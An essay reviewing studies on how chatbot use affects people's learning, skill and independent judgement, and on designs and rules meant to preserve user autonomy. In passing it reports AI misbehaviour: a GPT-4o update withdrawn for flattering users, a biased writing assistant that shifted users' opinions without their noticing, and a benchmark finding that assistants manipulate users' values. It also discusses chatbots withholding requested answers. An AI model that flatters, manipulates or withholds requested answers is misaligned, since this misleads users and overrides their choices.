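In other experiments, people also generally did less work when they used chatbots. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes one in which people who researched a subject with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but engaged with the subject in less depth. Digital Today reports an eight-day comparison of ChatGPT and Google Search, by researchers at Georgia Tech, the University of Michigan and elsewhere, in which chatbot users may have learned less.

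Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people research and compare products using either a conventional search engine or a search tool based on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied. They chose about as accurately as people using ordinary search when the tool's information was reliable, but when it was wrong they relied on it too much and chose less accurately.

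Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the missing premise directly, because it compares chatbots with search and includes errors. It supports the premise, though people lost accuracy only where the tool failed. Comparing products also has a definite answer. Someone choosing a car does not usually need to understand the car market, but someone writing advice or deciding whether to take a drug for years may need to know the reasons behind an answer.

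### What people report and do outside the laboratory

People may take more care over their own work than over a researcher's puzzles. A survey published in 2025 by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues covered 319 people who worked mainly with information and used generative AI at least once a week. They described 936 uses of it, and said whether they had thought critically each time and how much effort it had taken. Those with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

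The survey also suggests that AI changes what people think about. Workers said they spent less effort gathering information and writing a first draft, and more on checking the answer, fitting it to their purpose and overseeing the task. This suggests that many were offloading rather than surrendering. But these are self-reports, and workers who accept an answer without thinking may not remember that there was anything to check. The survey also cannot show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, since they may rightly have more confidence in it on easy tasks that need little thought.

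The finding about trust agrees with Shaw and Nave's, which was based on observed behaviour rather than on what participants remembered. In both cases, trust is a fault only if it exceeds the system's reliability. A worker who trusts the AI to reformat a table but not to advise on tax law may be thinking critically exactly where she should.

Browsing records, which do not rely on self-report, suggest that people do not simply stop exploring once they have a chatbot. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used an American panel to follow 4,394 people who began using language models regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. They compared each person's browsing before and after this point with that of people who had not yet started. New users visited a wider range of websites, and this increase shrank over the following weeks but did not disappear. Their use of search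 engines rose briefly and then declined, though the later estimates are imprecise.

Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 226 Chrome users in 2025. Among those who used language models, sessions that included both a model and a search engine covered an average of 20.8 different sites, compared with 17.1 for search-only sessions and a little over 6 for model-only sessions. About 60 per cent of the model-only sessions kept returning to one site, often the chatbot itself. Model-only sessions were also shorter, and after adjusting for session length and differences between users, they found no significant difference in breadth between model-only and search-only sessions. Combined sessions still covered about two more sites than search-only sessions.

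Gholami and colleagues found that in sessions without a chatbot, people visited an average of 17.2 sites if Google or another search engine had shown an AI summary, and 12.1 if it had not. Chapekis and colleagues had found that people click on fewer results when such a summary appears. Both findings can be true because Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on the results page, while Gholami and colleagues counted every site visited in a session, including sites unrelated to the search.

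Gholami and colleagues treat their results about sessions as descriptive, not causal. Someone planning a move abroad, for example, may start using a chatbot and visit dozens of new sites because of the move. Search engines also tend to show AI summaries for complicated questions, and people browse more for those questions anyway. The number of sites visited is a poor measure of judgement. A typical search session lasted nearly two hours, long enough to include reading the news, checking a bank balance and buying shoes. Someone who reads two good pages closely could judge a matter better than someone who visits 20 sites without comparing any accounts.

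In the records of what people asked, about two-thirds of conversations with language models sought information. In these, people asked for an explanation roughly 60 per cent of the time and a summary 24 per cent of the time, but asked a plain factual question only about 4 per cent of the time. Most of these requests therefore required the system to choose what to include. In sessions that used both a search engine and a chatbot, people who switched and did not switch back went from search to the chatbot 60 per cent of the time and from the chatbot to search 40 per cent. People therefore more often ended their search for information with the chatbot, though a sizeable minority went on to a search engine, where they could have compared the chatbot's answer with other sources.

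## Experiments on what people can do afterwards without AI, 2023 to 2026

Shaw and Nave tested people who could consult a chatbot at any moment. Someone who relies on one for months might also become worse at doing the task alone. This matters for autonomy even if the chatbot is nearly always right, because a doctor who can no longer read a scan has little basis for questioning a program's result and would have trouble noticing if the program began to fail.

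AI could reduce what people can do in three ways. They might lose a practised skill because they stop using it, which researchers call deskilling. Learners might never acquire a skill because AI does their exercises for them. Yuhe Ke and colleagues call this "never-skilling" in a 2026 paper on medical education. People might also lose general abilities that every skill draws on, such as attention and working memory. The evidence so far is strongest for never-skilling.

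### A school trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

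KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The practice work alone would therefore have misled a teacher about who was learning.

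Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". This is plausible, but the trial cannot show that holding back answers made GPT Tutor safer, because GPT Tutor also included input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. GPT Tutor avoided the harm but did not improve learning, despite the pupils' excellent practice scores.

### Fractions and reading

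Adults can show a similar effect within 15 minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first experiment, people did 12 fraction problems, either alone or with access to GPT-5. The chatbot already had the solutions and would give one to anyone who typed "answer?". It was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems. People who had had access to the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

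The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but those with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. This excluded about 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so more weak performers probably stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank, with 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 per cent for the other. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap, with 76 per cent for the AI group against 89 per cent, and people who had used AI again skipped more questions.

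How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems by themselves. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the 77 per cent for people who never had the chatbot. But people chose how to use it, so the comparison may partly reflect who they were. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89 per cent, and something other than AI use must explain why they did better than people who never had it, since neither group used it.

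The experiments provide little evidence about lasting harm. The people without AI had just practised on their own, while those who copied answers had hardly practised at all. Some may also have been less motivated after losing a tool that made the task easy, particularly as their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours, but they cite a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting drop in performance.

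Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do alone. If so, they would become worse at judging their own abilities, and so worse at deciding when to overrule an authority. This is a conjecture, and the experiments did not ask people to judge later AI answers. Someone who cannot work with fractions will probably miss more of a chatbot's mistakes about them, but the Turkish trial did not test this either.

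### Ten years of mathematics homework

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for such effects in ordinary study, using records from McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform, Aleks. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but some Aleks problems require them to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

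In 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, the relative time students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent in college and 31 per cent in high school over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 9 per cent in middle school and did not detectably change among fifth-graders, who probably had less freedom to use chatbots. On a separate test that colleges use to place students in courses, students became about 12 per cent faster on word problems when unsupervised, but no faster when supervised. These results are good evidence that many older students were getting answers from AI.

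The evidence that they learned less is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 6,698 supervised answers to randomly assigned questions on the placement test. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to a graph problem (plausible range 2 to 44 per cent). Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* reports that students became "25% less likely" to answer correctly, which overstates the fall because it confuses odds with probability. If students used to get 60 per cent right, a 25 per cent cut in the odds, from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.13 to 1, would leave them getting 53 per cent right, whereas a 25 per cent cut in the probability would leave them getting 45 per cent right.

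Without supervision, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use could push the two results in opposite directions, while a change in courses or in the student population could not. But the two results may have separate causes. Cheating would raise unsupervised scores whether or not students' knowledge had changed. If students had become weaker readers after the pandemic school closures, their supervised scores would have fallen more on word problems than on graphs. The answers go back only to mid-2020, so they cannot be compared with answers from before the pandemic.

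Nobody recorded which students used AI, and the placement test and study-time records covered different students. Four of the five authors also work for McGraw Hill. The fall in supervised scores fits the Turkish trial, where random assignment gives much better grounds for blaming the chatbot, but by itself it does not show that AI reduced learning.

### Help that leaves the learner some work

AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics with help written by ChatGPT or by human tutors, or with no help. Those given ChatGPT's help gained 17 per cent between the first test and the second, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given none. The difference in gains between the ChatGPT and tutor groups could have been due to chance. An earlier experiment with 77 people, *Learning gain differences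 between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), had found significant gains only with the human-written hints. In both experiments ChatGPT's help was written in advance, so people could not ask it to do the whole exercise, as they can with a chatbot open during homework.

Rules about what the AI may do seem to help as well. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could discuss strategy but not supply answers, and reports that AI can help students manage their own learning under these rules. Entrepreneur also mentions a Middlebury College study of more than 200 undergraduates, in which those who used AI like a tutor scored higher on tests and wrote better essays than those who had it draft their essays. If the students chose how to use it, though, the better ones may simply have preferred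 tutoring.

The Czech news channel ČT24 describes a 2026 research review that reached a similar conclusion. It found that the effect depends largely on whether people use AI to replace their thinking or as a partner in it. Someone who asks AI for the solution to a mathematics problem misses the practice, while someone who uses it to fill gaps in her knowledge may learn. In one example, school mathematics students who did not ask AI for answers progressed as well as classmates without AI. This example sounds very much like the Turkish trial, so the review may not be independent support for that trial's findings.

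Which chatbot people use may matter less than how they use it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between platforms or between older and newer models. It also found none between kinds of learning task, so it does not directly support the idea that the way people use AI is what counts. The Turkish trial, which gave similar pupils two versions of the same model, is stronger evidence for that idea. However, most people in the second fractions experiment asked for answers when left to themselves.

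### Doctors who already have the skill

Students who copy answers fail to learn something new, but it is harder to establish whether AI also makes experts lose what they already know. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI program for spotting growths. The clinics were in a trial that turned the program on for some days and off for others, so their doctors still did many examinations without it.

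The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the program arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). In the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues allowed for patients' age and sex, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

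But the clinics had also become busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who thinks the heavier workload alone could have lowered the detection rate. Even with the AI program on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than without it a few months earlier. Declining skill could explain this, but so could tired doctors or patients with fewer adenomas.

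If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average and are very unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

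Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth, not necessarily an adenoma).

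| | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after it was taken away they did no better than before, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed. But the program had not helped them while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Given the margin of error, their rate could also have fallen to about 23 per cent, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one.

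Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that such an effect could fade once the AI is gone. A three-year study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues fits this suggestion poorly, because its 53 doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in unaided examinations, while the others did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that all the doctors worked at one centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system. The doctors' three years of extra experience could also have hidden a loss of skill.

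*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together with the Norwegian results, this makes the loss of a practised skill a reasonable worry, but not an established effect. A hospital could check for it among its own staff by turning the program off for randomly chosen patients and recording what the doctors find.

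### Essays, brain signals and general ability

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is the study people most often cite for the claim that AI weakens the mind. They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Signals from different parts of the brain were least closely linked in people who used ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned for a later session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could use it. Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* reports that the work had not been peer-reviewed, and that Kosmyna and her colleagues warn that the study was small and that its conclusions apply only to writing essays.

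Such recordings can show that people's brains were working differently during a task, which is to be expected when someone asks a chatbot for paragraphs and so does less composing. Weaker links between signals do not show that the brain was harmed, or that the person would reason worse about something else the next day. Even the later session, with so few people, could not distinguish a lasting change from unfamiliarity with writing the essay alone.

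Surveys have a different weakness, which is that they can find a correlation without showing what caused it. Refractor describes a 2025 survey of more than 600 people in which those who used AI most scored lowest on critical thinking. Heavy use might have made them worse at it, but people who find critical thinking difficult also have more reason to ask a chatbot.

There is no good evidence yet that AI reduces general abilities. The reviewers whose work ČT24 describes think such effects are possible over decades, and they also worry about children at critical stages of development. By 2026, people had not used chatbots long enough for anyone to observe effects over decades, and a child who was ten when ChatGPT appeared was only about fourteen.

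## Designs and rules meant to keep users judging for themselves, 2021 to 2026

If people accept AI answers too readily, designers can change how and when a system presents its answers. Most proposals make users do some thinking they could otherwise skip, which takes time and sometimes reduces accuracy.

### Answering first, or waiting

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they decide. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to go through a checklist or rule out a second diagnosis before they act. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, and gave an explanation,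 but it chose the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's advice at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people in these forcing designs followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who saw the advice at once. They also found the right ingredient more often, 27 per cent of the time compared with 8 per cent. But people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so the forcing designs prevented less than half of the harm from the bad advice.

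Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (people were right 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without). These averages imply that when the AI was correct, people were right about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without. If so, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. That threshold is very rough, because the five-point loss could be due to chance. Still, forcing makes more sense with a mediocre assistant than with an excellent one. Forcing also takes time. Participants spent an average of 15 minutes on a session of 26 questions, so a 30-second wait at each would be a heavy burden.

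Participants rated the forcing designs slightly lower on average than the others, 3.62 against 3.78 out of 5, a difference that could be chance, although users' dislike of forcing is often cited as its main drawback. They did find the forcing designs more complex. Participants who said they would like to use a design tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard gained more from forcing on the complete answer, including the substitute, than people who don't, but both groups got much better at spotting the right ingredient.

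Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. *Who Does What* mentions studies in which forcing may have worsened automation bias.

Whether starting without a chatbot helps may depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. People who began without a chatbot wrote better essays than those who had one from the start when given 30 minutes, but worse essays when given 10. The extra time hardly helped people who had the chatbot from the start, and with 30 minutes they also remembered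 less of the documents than those who began without it. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so users probably could not tell which arrangement worked better for them.

### Systems that ask questions

A system could also question its user. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but that an AI that steers them towards good choices would take away their autonomy. He proposes AI that works like a philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student faces the main questions about a subject but leaves the student to answer them.

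Koralus thinks a judgement is a person's own if she would keep it after considering the questions that matter. He calls this "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. In his example, someone in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after long reflection. If the delivery app shows her a banner about today's most popular dishes, she may order something else for fear of missing out, and regret it when she thinks about it. The app has made it harder for her to reach a choice she would stand by, even though it showed her nothing false and removed no option.

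This account of self-government is attractive because a person can get her questions from someone else and the conclusion is still her own. But Koralus reports no test of such a system. As an early sign that the goal is realistic, he cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers, however, had told the AI to argue people out of their beliefs, which a Socratic tutor does not do.

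Questions can also steer people. If a chatbot asked a patient three questions about a drug's side effects and none about strokes, it could turn her against the drug without saying anything untrue. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and says the system must itself seek the truth. The patient would then have to trust the chatbot to choose the right questions, and a missing question might be harder to notice than a wrong answer.

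Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a simpler kind of questioning. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and planted errors in three. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both, and some neither. People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate judgements. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that such questions reduce over-reliance therefore looks weak. The questions did not noticeably increase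 workload, and participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

Companies have built chatbot modes that question the user, mostly for students. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini a week later. Both lead students through a problem with questions and hints instead of solving it for them. In late 2025, Google and the tutoring company Eedi reported a trial in which 165 pupils at five British schools got help either from human tutors or from a Google teaching model. A human tutor checked each of the model's messages before sending it. Pupils helped by the model solved 66 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, against 61 per cent for those helped by human tutors. The result is encouraging, but the gap is small for a trial of that size, and the trial did not test the model without supervision.

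In the Turkish school trial, pupils given the hint-giving tutor could not switch to the ordinary chatbot. But a student using study mode at home can turn it off whenever she wants the answer, and the students who need it most may be the least likely to leave it on.

### Warnings, separate roles and practice

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss domain-specific autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own decisions within a particular field, such as medicine. They think it requires both competence and values that are really her own. A radiologist using an MRI scanner can see when a patient has failed to hold his breath, and knows the image will be poor. AI systems seldom give such signs that their output will be poor, as Lange also argued.

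Buijsman and colleagues want designers to build in defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a program's output. A program could warn its user when a case is unlike those in its training data, or a second program could supply facts that the first ignores. For example, NarxCare, which estimates whether American patients may be addicted to opioids, can count painkillers a patient bought for a pet. A second program could show that a vet prescribed them.

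They acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. One likely drawback is false alarms. Suppose a program makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a warning system flags 16 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the correct answers. The system will give 98 false alarms, and only about one warning in seven will be justified. Doctors who see many false alarms learn to ignore the warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue.

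Buijsman and colleagues have better evidence for giving people and AI separate jobs. They describe a Swedish study of breast screening by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, in which one radiologist and an AI program each read every mammogram, and a warning from either led to a closer look. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, with less work. The radiologist still read mammograms without seeing the program's result, which should protect both her skill and her independence. By contrast, in a study of consultants, those who let a language model write the first draft of a report did 23 per cent worse at solving the problem.

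When people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. They know of no results showing that this would help people notice an AI's failures. They also accept that some losses of autonomy do no harm. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may not mind the loss if she writes better code with AI.

Buijsman and colleagues think values are harder to protect. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The writers' own opinions shifted towards the assistant's, and most did not notice its bias. Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", such as a prompt that makes users stop and reflect, but say that this too needs more testing.

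### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and, as Fortune (2026) reported, expects to revise it. In the version online in June 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' "epistemic autonomy", which includes offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views, and "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude".

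Anthropic's main reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could affect society far more than one person could. Anthropic still wants Claude to say when a claim is false, and it treats deliberately vague answers as a kind of dishonesty. It also warns against needless caveats and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions. A patient who asks about her drug should therefore get a frank answer, though Anthropic leaves Claude to judge when encouraging her to think for herself becomes condescending.

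OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the first version, published in May 2024, OpenAI told models not to try to change anyone's mind. In 2025 it replaced this with the aim of seeking the truth together with the user. A model should have no agenda of its own, take an objective point of view by default, and describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly. If a user seems to be making a mistake, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also tells models not to use Socratic questioning, which is Koralus's method, unless the user asks for it, because it can feel confrontational.

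Such promises do not show how models behave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because it flattered users, although flattery already went against the company's Model Spec. Yuval Shany complains that Anthropic reveals little about how it uses the constitution to train Claude (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). He also thinks the constitution avoids the question of what Claude should do if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to a trustworthy flow of information.

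In 2025, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues came close to measuring compliance with such rules. Their HumanAgencyBench tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by encouraging users to learn, leaving important decisions to them and not manipulating their values. They found low to moderate support across the assistants tested. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Language models helped write the tests and marked the answers, so the scores depend partly on the marking model's judgement. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested.

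### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or form part of certain medical devices. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output.

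Awareness may not be enough, since Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which steps that made doctors think at the moment of decision worked better than teaching them about common errors. Article 14 comes closest to such a step in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Users may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

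The power to override a system also means little if people risk punishment for using it. Buijsman and colleagues report that American doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. A European hospital could likewise allow its doctors to reject a program's advice and then penalise those who did so often.

Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on one of the high-risk systems the Act lists, and the decision seriously affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must tell her what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Like the bank's explanation to the loan applicant, this could reveal a mistake in her records without showing that the model is reliable. EU data protection law already gives people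 a similar right when a decision is fully automated.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, because it is in a different part of the Act. But it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it may be hard to use before December 2027. Neither article normally helps a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about her drug at home.

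### Is it paternalism?

Suppose the patient asks a chatbot whether she can take a painkiller with her stroke drug, and it replies by asking what she thinks and why. She could fairly object that she is an adult who asked for an answer, and that the chatbot is withholding it for her own good. If autonomy is self-government, the chatbot seems not to respect hers, since she may have decided for good reasons to rely on it for this question.

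The paternalism objection is weak when people choose the restriction themselves, as a student does by turning on study mode or a client does by hiring a strict trainer. But a voluntary design may miss the people it would help most. Koralus mentions a similar problem with warning labels on sugary drinks, which have little effect on people with poor self-control and annoy people who never needed them.

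Another reply is that a system has to present its answers in some way, so no design is neutral. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges on these grounds. Koralus answers that although choices always have some setting, nobody has to design it to push people in a chosen direction. He points out that old towns have layouts that often nobody planned. His answer works less well for chatbots, because companies do design how chatbots answer. A company that makes its chatbot give one fluent, confident paragraph has already influenced how much its users think. This justifies asking whether a different default would be better, but it doesn't justify making the chatbot refuse to answer.

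Goldman defended some "epistemic paternalism" in 1991. Courts keep certain evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, because it might mislead them. He thought this could be justified if it led to more accurate verdicts. The argument does not easily extend to cognitive forcing, which may make people less accurate when the AI is usually right. Someone who defends forcing in those cases has to argue that understanding or skill is worth some extra mistakes, and a patient may reasonably disagree when the mistakes affect her own health.

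The best reply is that a person's thinking can matter to others. A hospital that makes its radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the program's score does so to protect patients, so it isn't treating the radiologists like children. Dellsén's argument for independent experts supports the same rule, and Anthropic's worry about millions of people adopting one model's views is also about more than each user's own good. These reasons are much weaker for the patient with a headache, whose question affects mainly herself. For her, a better design would answer at once and, as Marchal and colleagues propose, say when the answer would no longer hold. That takes her a few seconds and gives her something she can check.
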